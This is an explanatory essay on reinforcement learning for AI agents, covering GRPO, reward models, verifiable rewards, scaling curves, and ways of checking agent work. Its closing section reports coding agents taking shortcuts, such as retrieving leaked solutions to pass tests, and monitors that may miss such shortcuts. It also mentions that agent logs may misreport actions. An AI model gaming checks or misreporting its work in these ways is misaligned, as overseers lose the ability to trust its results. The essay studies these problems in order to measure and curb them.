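# What much better reinforcement learning would mean for AI agents, the economy and safety

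## How reinforcement learning turns a language model into an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and reward. The system attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) apply it after a model has learned to write, and it is now one of their main ways of producing agents. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. Wolfe's *Agentic RL* describes this as a loop in which the model writes some text, a program carries out any tool call in that text, and the result comes back to the model as more text. The loop repeats until the task is finished or hits a limit.

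Reinforcement learning is older than language models. Its famous early successes were systems that each mastered one game. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 but could only play Go. Until 2024, the main use of reinforcement learning on language models was to make them follow instructions and give answers people liked. According to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, laboratories had spent most of their computing power on teaching models to predict text, but during 2024 they moved a growing share to later stages of training. That September, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credited large-scale reinforcement learning with teaching o1 to use that working productively.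 The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for building a comparable model in January 2025. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) places the shift to agents after o3, an OpenAI model that combined this kind of reasoning with tool use.

### Learning to predict text

A language model starts as a network with random settings. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed it trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the settings slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that pretraining reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality, so a correct proof and a botched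 one count the same. Treating all tokens equally also lets pretraining scale well, because nobody has to label the text.

The pretrained model knows a great deal but is awkward to use, because it continues a question like any other text and may not answer it. Developers therefore train it in the same way on a much smaller, curated set of instructions paired with good responses. After this step, called supervised fine-tuning, the model starts answering questions.

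People have to write demonstrations, and a model that copies them is unlikely to find a better approach than its teachers used. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, gives this limit as a reason for using no demonstrations in one experiment. Reinforcement learning needs only tasks and a way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

Reinforcement learning researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The model samples each token from these probabilities, so its attempts at the same task vary, and the training described below depends on that variation.

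### One training step

When a model is trained to fix a bug, for example, the task is a description of the bug and a request to repair it. The environment consists of the task and the tools and surroundings the agent works with, in this case a copy of the code and the means to edit and run it. The model attempts the task eight times from the same starting point. Each attempt, from the first step to the score, is called an episode.

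A checker then gives each attempt a number, called the reward. The checker can be a program, another model or a person. Here it is a program that runs the project's tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. Suppose two of the eight attempts pass.

A reward of 1 means little by itself. On an easy task it is routine, and on a hard one it is worth learning from. The training process therefore needs something to compare it with, and the most widely used comparison comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It judges each attempt against the other attempts at the same task. The result is the attempt's advantage:

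advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The mean is 2/8, or 0.25. The two passes are each 0.75 above it and the six failures are each 0.25 below it, which gives squared distances of 0.5625 (twice) and 0.0625 (six times). Their average is 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.433. A pass gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and a failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures depend on which formula for the standard deviation the programmer picks. Dividing the sum of the squared distances by seven instead of eight gives +1.62 and −0.54.

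The training process then updates the model to make the tokens in the two passing attempts more probable and those in the six failing attempts less probable, in proportion to each attempt's advantage. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the update doesn't identify which line of the fix mattered. But over thousands of tasks, habits that turn up more often in passing attempts become more probable, and the effects of accidents roughly cancel out.

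GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model. It compares each token's new probability with its old one, stops giving credit for changes beyond a set range, and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy. Wang and colleagues explain that without such limits, an update can destroy abilities the model gained in pretraining.

The rarer a result is among the attempts at a task, the more weight GRPO gives it. If only one attempt in eight had passed, it would have received +2.65 and each failure −0.38. If seven had passed, the single failure would have received −2.65.

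If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The formula strictly gives zero divided by zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator.) The model then learns nothing from the task, although the eight attempts took just as much computation to produce.

This problem is common on hard tasks. A model that solves a task one time in ten will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, and one that solves it one time in a hundred will do so 92% of the time. *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling and discards any task on which all the attempts scored the same, until the batch contains only tasks with mixed results. The discarded attempts still use computing time. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that it takes 1/(p(1−p)) − 1 attempts, on average, to see both a success and a failure when the chance of success is p. That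 comes to about 10 attempts at a 10% success rate, and by the same formula about 100 at 1%. At a success rate of zero, no number of attempts is enough, so this kind of training can only work on tasks that the model already solves occasionally. Earlier training has to make those first successes possible.

DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on about 5.3 million attempts at answering questions. It ran 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any human demonstrations of reasoning. The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to check its own working and try alternative approaches, which nobody had explicitly taught it to do. The pretrained model could already solve some competition problems, so training had some correct answers to reinforce.

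### Where the reward comes from

One person couldn't read and score five million attempts, so human preference usually enters training indirectly. In the procedure that Wang and colleagues describe, people rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and developers break each ranking into pairs (nine answers give 36). A second model, the reward model, then learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer. If the scores are equal, the odds are even, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred. From then on, the reward model scores the answers instead of people. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, although the reward is a prediction of what the raters would have liked.

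For some tasks, a program can score the result without relying on anyone's opinion, by comparing a final answer with the known solution or running tests on new code. A reward set this way is called a verifiable reward. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which keeps the setup of human-feedback training but replaces the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. These tests are inexpensive to run, and writing style doesn't affect the score. But they work only for results that someone has found a way to test automatically.

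The source of the reward and the comparison within the group are separate choices. DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, used a learned reward model. For the final version of R1, DeepSeek used automatic rules for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for general helpfulness and harmlessness. It added the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training against them risked reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without the quality they are supposed to measure.

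Whatever its source, the reward only approximates the intended objective, meaning what the designers or users wanted. Training raises the reward, which advances the intended objective only to the extent that the two agree.

### When the task is a long series of tool calls

Zhang and colleagues formally describe what changes when an attempt is more than a single piece of writing. In the single-answer case, an episode consists of one prompt and one response, and the model sees its whole environment. An agent's episode has many steps, and it sees only part of its environment. A coding agent, for example, knows only the files it has opened. An agent's actions include tool calls that change the environment, and the same action can have different results. Rewards may come only at the end or also for progress along the way. Training tries to raise the expected total reward over the whole episode,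 usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

Training agents is also harder in practice. In the coding experiments of *Li²SAO* (2026), every attempt runs in its own sealed container with the right version of the right project. Wolfe explains that agents edit files, so eight attempts sharing one workspace would interfere with each other. He quotes one team that launched 512 containers at once and crashed the software that managed them. Running the attempts also takes most of the time. In one experiment on software tasks in *PEARL* (2026), it accounted for 81.8% of the total running time, even with four times as many processors as were used to update the model.

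Developers leave text returned by a tool out of the training update, because the model reads that text but did not write it. Wolfe describes this practice in his account of ToRL, an experiment in which a model could write and run code while it solved mathematics problems. The researchers rewarded correct answers and provided no worked examples of tool use. Over the first 100 steps, the share of problems that the model solved by writing code rose from 40% to 80%. This is a clear case of trial and reward teaching a model to use a tool, though the tool was simple and most runs allowed a single call per problem.

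Longer episodes make it harder to tell which actions deserve credit. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) observes that a wrong tool call early on may not cause visible problems until many turns later, and that an agent can stop too soon while still sounding fluent. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent makes mistakes for forty turns of a 300-turn episode, then finds the bug and passes the tests, the update makes those mistakes more probable along with the actions that found the bug.

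One answer is to reward intermediate steps, but it is easy to pick the wrong ones. ToRL penalized code that would not run, but this did not help, perhaps because it made the model too cautious about writing code. Another answer is a critic, a second network that estimates, at each point in an episode, how well the attempt is likely to turn out. An action that raises this estimate gets a positive advantage, even in the middle of a long attempt. Critics were standard before GRPO. DeepSeekMath dropped them because a critic is typically about as large as the model being trained and is hard to train well when the only reward comes at the end.

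Long agent tasks have brought critics back. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) address the delay that arises when a group of attempts cannot be compared until the slowest one finishes. Their method makes one attempt per task, uses it as soon as it ends, and relies on a critic for the comparison. With 128 attempts per update, it covers 128 tasks, while their GRPO runs covered 16 with the same number of attempts. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, a model that began at 23.0% reached 27.0% with an improved GRPO and 29.8% with the new method. The gap between the two methods is about 14 problems out of 500, which is too small to be strong evidence, though the new method also did better on four sets of mathematics problems. Perhaps stronger evidence is that developers used it to train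 GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

The critic's return isn't settled either. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) uses neither a group nor a critic, and claims to be the first such method to keep working over long runs and on larger models. So far, the inventors of these methods have made most of the comparisons between them.

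## What it would mean for reinforcement learning to be much better

Most comparisons between training methods give one score per method after a fixed amount of training. These scores don't show whether the higher-scoring method would have kept improving, or whether the other would have caught up with another week of training. It takes at least four measurements to show how much better a method is and in what way.

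Better reinforcement learning could mean a higher ceiling, which is the score at which a training recipe levels off however much compute (processor time) it gets. It could also mean greater compute efficiency, so that the recipe approaches its ceiling faster as developers add compute. The amount a model learns from each episode matters more as episodes get longer, because a developer can run fewer of them with the same compute. Credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps in an episode contributed to the reward, also matters more in longer episodes. Progress on either should raise efficiency, the ceiling or both.

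### Telling a faster recipe from a higher one

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated ceiling from efficiency by fitting a curve to a model's score as training went on:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour), and R(C) is the share of test attempts that succeed at that point. R0 is the starting score and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the score is halfway from R0 to A, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that midpoint. On a graph where each step along the bottom multiplies compute by ten, the curve is a stretched S that rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens out.

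In an invented example, a recipe has R0 = 0.30, A = 0.61, Cmid = 4,000 and B = 1. After 16,000 GPU-hours, Cmid/C is 0.25, so the model has made 1/1.25, or 80%, of its possible gain of 0.31 and scores 0.55. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Recipe | 2,000 GPU-hours | 16,000 GPU-hours | 160,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Cmid halved to 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
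| B doubled to 2 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| A raised to 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Doubling B raises the score at 16,000 GPU-hours to 0.59. The original recipe needs 64,000 GPU-hours to reach that score, four times as much compute. Raising A to 0.80 raises the score to 0.70, which the original recipe can't reach with any amount of compute. In the 2,000-hour column, the recipe with the higher B scores below the original because the two curves don't cross until Cmid. A developer who compared them in a trial that short would have discarded the better recipe.

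Khatri and colleagues ran their experiments mainly on a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), using mathematics problems with known answers. They held back 1,000 problems from training and had the model attempt each one 16 times at every checkpoint. They tested design choices in short runs and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. Then they reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours to see which still mattered. The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In the largest run, they fitted a curve to the scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict scores over the next 50,000. The actual scores were close to the prediction.

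Most of the design choices changed efficiency (B) but had little effect on the ceiling (A). For example, one change kept the processors that generate attempts busy while others updated the model. This raised B considerably but hardly changed A.

The most striking exception was the numerical precision of the model's last layer. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the update is very sensitive to the mismatch. Using more precise (32-bit) numbers in that layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 in the baseline recipe, and three repeat runs put the margin of error on A at ±0.02. In the finished ScaleRL recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well without this fix, but the fix helped again on a larger model. Replacing the update formula from DAPO also raised the baseline's ceiling by a large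 margin, but within ScaleRL the old and new formulas reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in speed.

So a ceiling depends on the whole training recipe, and a change that appears to raise it may be fixing a fault that another change would also have fixed. Three increases in scale also raised the ceiling. With larger batches, performance improved more slowly at first but levelled off higher. Raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 had the same effect. A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the smaller model's performance with one-sixth of its reinforcement learning compute. All of these results come from single written answers to mathematics problems, with some code. Khatri and colleagues leave agents that act over many turns to future work.

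### How far the curves can predict

The S-shaped curve assumes that there is a ceiling. A simpler law doesn't:

R(C) = R0 + Blin × log(C/Cref)

Here Cref is a reference amount of compute, R0 is the score at that amount, and Blin sets the fixed number of points that each doubling of compute adds. The law has to fail eventually, because no score can pass 100%, but it could hold over the range of compute a developer can afford.

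Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both laws in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, using two training runs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fitted each law to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the run on mathematics problems alone stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the run that added coding problems flattened out, as the S-curve predicted. Both laws were reliable on mathematics and on the average across tests, but less so on coding and planning.

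The invented recipe shows why a good fit is weak evidence for either formula. It scores 0.455 at 4,000 GPU-hours and 0.548 at 16,000. A log-linear law through those two points predicts 0.59 at 32,000, and the S-curve predicts 0.58, a difference no larger than the margin of error that Khatri and colleagues measured. At 160,000 GPU-hours, the log-linear law predicts 0.70 and the S-curve predicts 0.60. The Berkeley team also offers a theoretical reason why the two formulas look alike. In a simplified model where training shifts probability towards reasoning strategies that work, both approximate the same process over a limited range.

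Neither law has been tested much over large increases in compute. The Berkeley test and the 100,000-hour ScaleRL run each covered a doubling, and the ScaleRL run on Llama 4 Scout covered just under a tripling (from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours). That is enough for deciding whether to let a run continue, but not for forecasting the result of ten or a hundred times more compute. A ceiling fitted before the scores have begun to flatten deserves little trust.

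### Spending the same compute differently

A developer with a fixed budget also has to choose how many problems to include in each update, how many attempts to make at each problem, and how many updates to run. The product of these three numbers is the total number of attempts. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to find the best combination, in experiments on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

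The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget, up to a point. On problems that the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, it climbed to 512, and raising it as high as 2,048 brought no further gain. On problems that the model solved at most one time in sixteen, it levelled off earlier, even though rare successes take more attempts to find. The proposed explanation is that on a hard set, most of the extra attempts go to problems the model never solves, so it is better to make more updates using the problems where it has begun to succeed. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best number stopped at 256 because the model began to overfit, improving on the training problems but not on new ones.

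Khatri and colleagues found that the number of attempts per problem made almost no difference. But they compared only 8 to 32 attempts and held the total size of each update fixed, so the two results are compatible.

The *IsoCompute* experiments also show that the same rise in average score can come from different kinds of improvement. On the easier problems, extra attempts mainly helped the model succeed on all of four tries. On the harder ones, they mainly helped it succeed on at least one. In the Berkeley experiments, the most common pattern was that single-try success rose while the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 tries fell. There were exceptions, such as a reasoning task called BoxNet, where single-try success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%. Single-try success matters most for an agent that works unattended, but the range of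 problems a model can occasionally solve limits what further training can build on.

### How much an episode can teach

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues that reinforcement learning on long tasks is extremely inefficient. He compares how much information a model receives during reinforcement learning with how much it receives during pre-training.

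Ord starts from the reward. A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information on average, and it reaches that maximum only when the model has an even chance of passing. The average falls to 0.47 bits if the model passes 10% of the time, and to 0.08 bits at 1%, because the result is easier to predict. This is correct for pass/fail rewards, but rewards can also give partial credit. Ord acknowledges that partial credit could carry more information, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

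Ord next estimates how much information pretraining provides per token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Some tokens are much more common than others, which lowers the figure to about 11, and a model that has already learned a lot can predict most of the remaining information from the preceding text. That leaves about three bits per token for most of pretraining. As a check, he divides GPT-4's storage capacity, which he estimates at about 30 trillion bits, by its roughly 10 trillion tokens of training text, which also gives three. But some bits are more useful than others. Ord points out that much of the internet is hardly worth learning, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful.

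The remaining premise is that episodes are long. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per competition problem in its first version and about 23,000 in the next. Ord guesses that a model might write a million tokens for an agent task that takes a skilled person an hour or two. At that length, reinforcement learning yields one bit per million tokens, while pretraining yields three bits per token, so reinforcement learning provides roughly a millionth as much information for the same compute.

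Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may fall far short of them in either kind of training. He says there is room for the argument "to carry a lot less weight" than it first appears to. Still, a factor of a million would remain a large gap even if the estimate were off by a good deal, and he has to explain why reinforcement learning has worked so well anyway.

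Ord thinks this is because reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose. Ord therefore expects further reinforcement learning to improve models greatly on the tasks that developers train them for, but to bring fewer unexpected gains on other tasks. He calls this a hypothesis, and the evidence is mixed. When the Berkeley team trained Qwen and Gemma models on mathematics, performance on other kinds of task rose in some cases and fell in others.

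### Whether the returns are as poor as Ord estimates

Reinforcement learning yields little information per episode, which suggests that adding compute should bring poor returns. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) measures those returns using charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning models. The launch of o1 included two graphs of its score on the AIME mathematics competition, one plotted against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference compute, which is the compute a model uses when it answers. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to about 66%.

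The second slope is about half as steep, so an equal gain needs twice as many factors of ten. Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later chart covering both o1 and o3 shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which fits. (Straight-line arithmetic on the two sets of readings gives about 4,300 and 7,400 for a rise from 20% to 80%, so 10,000 is a figure rounded up.)

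*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, disputes how much anyone can conclude from this, objecting that Ord read slopes off a handful of points on a graph with no numbers on its horizontal axis. The November 2025 version of Ord's essay supplies the missing numbers with a labelled copy of the graph, which confirms the hundredfold range, but the small number of points remains a problem. Both training curves also come from one company and one mathematics competition, and Ord knows of no others that OpenAI has published.

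Epoch also objects that training recipes improve. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as GRPO's. By Ord's arithmetic, doubling the slope would halve the number of factors of ten, so 10,000 would shrink to 100, the same as for inference. Epoch cautions that this comparison used much less compute than o1 and o3 did, so the result may not carry over. The comparison does show that the 10,000 describes OpenAI's methods in 2024 and 2025, when reinforcement learning was a small part of the bill and the company had little reason to economise on it. The charts don't show that the figure is fixed.

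There is also a gap between Ord's theory and his measurements. Suppose that a model always learns a ten-thousandth as much from reinforcement learning as from pretraining with the same compute. A developer then needs 10,000 times the compute to reach any given score. On a logarithmic graph, this moves the whole curve to the right but leaves its slope unchanged, so from any given score, a tenfold increase in compute still adds as many points as it would have without the handicap. The curve gets flatter only if the handicap grows during training.

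Compute per episode probably grows during training, because episodes get longer. If episode length rises in proportion to the number of episodes so far, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute yields only ten times as many episodes. If progress depends on the logarithm of the number of episodes, the slope against compute is then half what it would have been with episodes of constant length. This could explain part of Ord's result, but not his most pessimistic figure, that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would take a 1,000,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, or three times as many factors of ten. Developers have some control over episode length, so they may be able to reduce this effect. If part of the flattening comes from overfitting to a limited set of tasks, more tasks would also help.

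Ord's practical conclusion depends on how much reinforcement learning adds to total training compute. It began as a tiny part of training: Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's share at 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. A tenfold increase from there adds relatively little to the total. Once reinforcement learning and pretraining use equal compute, which an xAI chart suggests had happened with Grok 4 by July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. After that, the total grows almost as fast as the reinforcement learning does. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the original web version of the essay, published in October 2025, Ord expected that after GPT-5 there might be room for one more tenfold increase before further scaling greatly raised total compute. In the November version, he allows for a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

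If developers can't get much further by scaling up training compute, they have to rely on letting models think for longer, which customers pay for every time they use the model. Epoch agrees that for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning, and that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from making longer outputs useful. But it estimates that the price of reaching any fixed level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, so a new ability is expensive mainly at first.

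The replies cast more doubt on Ord's exact numbers than on his main point. Learning from a single pass-or-fail result gets harder as tasks get longer, and better training methods that use the same kind of reward don't remove that limit. Researchers are trying several ways to remove it by changing what the model learns from.

### Getting more out of each episode

The simplest idea is partial credit. If a bug fix has to pass ten tests, the reward can be the share it passes. That gives eleven possible results instead of two, which raises the most information a reward can carry from 1 bit to about 3.5. Partial credit also helps when every attempt in a group fails, a case where GRPO otherwise gets no training signal. If eight failed fixes passed different numbers of tests, they get different rewards, so training can favour the ones that passed the most.

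However, the attempt with the highest partial score isn't always the closest to a real solution. A fix that passes nine tests by working around the bug may be further from one than a fix that passes four but targets the cause. The score also still comes only at the end, so partial credit grades the whole episode more finely but doesn't show which steps earned the grade.

A critic, the second network that estimates how well an attempt is likely to turn out, lets training judge each step separately. Suppose the critic puts an agent's chance of fixing a bug at 25%. The agent edits the wrong file, and the estimate drops to 10%. It then reads an error log and finds the cause, which raises the estimate to 70%. Finally, it writes a fix that passes the tests, which brings the chance of success to 100%. The changes are −15, +60 and +30 percentage points. Training would make the wrong edit less likely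 and reading the log much more likely, even though both were part of the same successful attempt.

The three changes add up to 0.75, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting estimate of 0.25. A plain comparison with an average reward of 0.25 would have assigned the same 0.75 to every step, including the wrong edit. The critic divides a fixed total among the steps, and it does this well only if its estimates are good. It has to learn those estimates from the same scarce rewards, so it can't create information the rewards don't contain, but it can apply what it learned from earlier episodes. Bringing critics back has produced modest gains so far, as in the software experiments by Hou and colleagues.

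Written feedback adds new information. When a program crashes, the error message often names the line and the type of mistake, but ordinary training reduces all of that to a reward of zero. At Ord's rate of three bits per token, a 50-token message could hold around 150 bits, though much of the message would be boilerplate.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) presents text feedback as a middle way between a bare score and a full demonstration, which takes a lot of work to write. The critiques are available only in training, so the model has to learn to do without them. In one of the paper's two methods, the model answers, receives a critique and answers again, and is then trained to give the improved answer on the first try. The other method trains the model to predict the critique. Both beat strong baselines across the benchmarks in the study.

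*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a related idea to individual tokens. It gives the model feedback on an attempt and looks at how the model's predictions for each next token change. The model is then trained to make these better-informed predictions without the feedback. This provides a training signal for every token instead of one number at the end, and it requires no stronger model or separate reward model. The method improved both final accuracy and the amount learned per attempt in scientific reasoning, tool use and competitive programming. It also helped where the environment returned only a score, by using successful attempts as feedback on failed ones. It doesn't work for a model that can't make use of the feedback.

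### Letting machines find the learning rule

People designed all of these methods through a lot of trial and error. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for Google DeepMind's DiscoRL system, describes an attempt to automate the search. DiscoRL replaces the usual hand-written update formula with a neural network, the meta-network, which takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how to adjust the agent. The meta-network starts out random, so its adjustments are useless at first. Many agents learn under it, each in its own game. The discovery process then calculates how to change the meta-network so that the agents score higher, makes a small change in that direction and repeats. At the end, developers freeze the meta-network and use it as the update rule for training new agents.

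DiscoRL is also relevant to credit assignment. A conventional critic predicts a quantity that its designers chose, such as the chance of success. DiscoRL's agents make extra predictions that have no assigned meaning, and the learning rule determines what they come to represent. Some of these predictions turned out to anticipate large rewards. The researchers discovered one rule on 57 Atari games and a stronger one on 103 games, and tested both on games not used to discover them. The rules beat or rivalled the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and they improved as the researchers added more varied games.

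The released 103-game rule did less well in an independent test. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, trained agents with it and with DQN, an algorithm published in 2015, and DQN did better on four of six games. Gaspard's agents were much smaller than DeepMind's, read numbers instead of images, and trained for only 4 million steps, but a rule that is better in general should ideally be better under these conditions too. Discovering a rule also takes a lot of computation. DeepMind's 103-game rule took 2,048 processor cores running for 60 hours, and the need for many different games adds to the work. Gaspard tried to meet that need with sixteen games generated from random neural networks. The resulting rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 games in the evaluation, but it lost to DQN on all six human-designed ones.

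These agents learned games from scratch, which is very different from improving a language model that already knows a lot. Other groups have language models write candidate algorithms as code, then keep the ones that work. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this produced algorithms competitive with established ones across a range of environments, even though standard components such as a critic were not built in.

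Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to language model training in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*. In their system, a Gemini model proposes a change to GRPO, writes the code, runs the training and records what it learned for the next proposal. The system tested 64 algorithms, including GRPO, on a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. The best one changed how strongly rare successes count and raised a weighted average over six benchmarks from 47.8 to 52.5. Several other successful variants kept the signals for correctness, format and efficiency from interfering with one another, which is also a concern when designing partial credit.

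The search used that same weighted average to decide which algorithms to build on, so the winner's score probably overstates how good it is, because the best of 64 noisy results tends to be partly luck. Most of the gain came from the competition problems, while scores on two of the three larger benchmarks fell slightly. The biggest single improvement, from 26.7% to 43.3% on AIME 2025, means five more problems solved out of 30, with 32 tries allowed at each.

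## Which kinds of work can be given a reward

A better learning rule still needs a reward to learn from. Mathematics and programming came first because a program can mark the result, but no program can fully mark the results of most paid work. For that work, a model can grade the result against a written list of criteria (a rubric), a person can judge it, or developers can wait for a real-world outcome, such as a sale or the result of an experiment. Developers could check many jobs in all four ways, but each would reward something slightly different.

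### Four checks on one job

Suppose a retailer asks an agent to build a data pipeline. Every night, this program will collect the day's sales from 200 shops, remove duplicate records and produce a table of revenue by product.

A program can check the pipeline against a sample of past sales with a known correct answer. Once someone has written the tests, each check uses a little processor time and takes seconds or minutes. The time adds up over a training run, and *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes running tests as an important bottleneck in training coding agents. Tests also miss errors their author didn't think of. If the sample contains no refunds, a pipeline that counts refunds as sales still passes every test.

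For longer jobs, developers can put a checker at each stage. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) does this for software upgrades, migrations and speed improvements. Most of its checkers also repeat earlier tests, so an agent generally can't pass a new stage by breaking previous work. For speed improvements, the reward is 1 if the output is correct and the code beats the speedup of a reference solution. Wrong code gets zero, however fast it is.

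A model with a rubric can assess what the tests leave out, such as whether the code handles refunds and whether a colleague could maintain it. This takes a few model calls per attempt and usually minutes at most. But the model's verdict is an opinion, and a confident explanation can sway it. The judge may also have bad evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that the log of an attempt may not match what the agent did, and that a judge relying on old copies of web pages will reward an agent for finding an outdated fact.

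An experienced data engineer might notice that the pipeline puts sales made just after midnight on the wrong day, because she knows how the finance department uses the table. Suppose her review takes an hour. At that rate, checking the 5.3 million attempts that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero would keep about 2,650 people busy for a year. Developers therefore pay experts mainly to write tasks and rubrics, or to rank the answers that train a reward model. (Firms that use agents face the same expense when they check the work.)

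The retailer can also run the pipeline and see what happens. If the shops stop running out of stock and the annual accounts balance, the pipeline probably works, and nobody had to guess in advance what would matter. But this test takes months, mistakes cost money, and a good season can hide the pipeline's faults. GRPO would also need eight copies of the same year that differed only in the agent's work, and the retailer can observe only one.

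In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls work "grindable" if developers can run many attempts in parallel against a copy that behaves the same way every time. He thinks this partly explains why agents have improved more slowly at using websites than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. A thousand agents can each have a copy of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. Building a business or winning a court case is even harder to repeat. Phone tasks are also hard to repeat because, according to *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a complete reset takes several minutes and doesn't take back a social media post.

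### Four rewards for coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper from Alibaba, describes trials of several kinds of checker on coding agents. The aim was a checker that is cheap enough for training, covers most of what the user wants (faithfulness) and still works when a stronger model exploits its weaknesses (robustness). The paper argues that most checkers meet only two of these three requirements. Tests are cheap and fairly robust but cover little of what the user wants. Model judges are cheap and cover more, but a strong model can exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust but too expensive.

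The team built bug-fixing tasks from changes that programmers had made to public projects, and checked solutions with the tests that came with those changes. Some tasks were unfair because their instructions referred to private Slack discussions or their tests accepted only output that reproduced a spelling mistake. Such faults were much more common among tasks that the model never solved, so a task can look difficult only because its instructions or tests are faulty.

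The model also found shortcuts. In 4.3% of attempts, it retrieved material that gave away the solution, and 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. The team then trained one model on tests alone and another with a monitor that read the record of each attempt and penalized suspicious behaviour. The table gives averages over three sets of real programming tasks, and the last column is the sum of the other two.

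| Training reward | Passed with no detected shortcut | Passed with a detected shortcut | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 40.2% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| Tests and monitor | 60.5% | 0.6% | 61.1% |

A developer who saw only the last column would have chosen the worse model. But the 0.6% may be too low, because the team used the same monitor to penalize shortcuts and to count them. A shortcut that the monitor couldn't detect would count as a proper solution.

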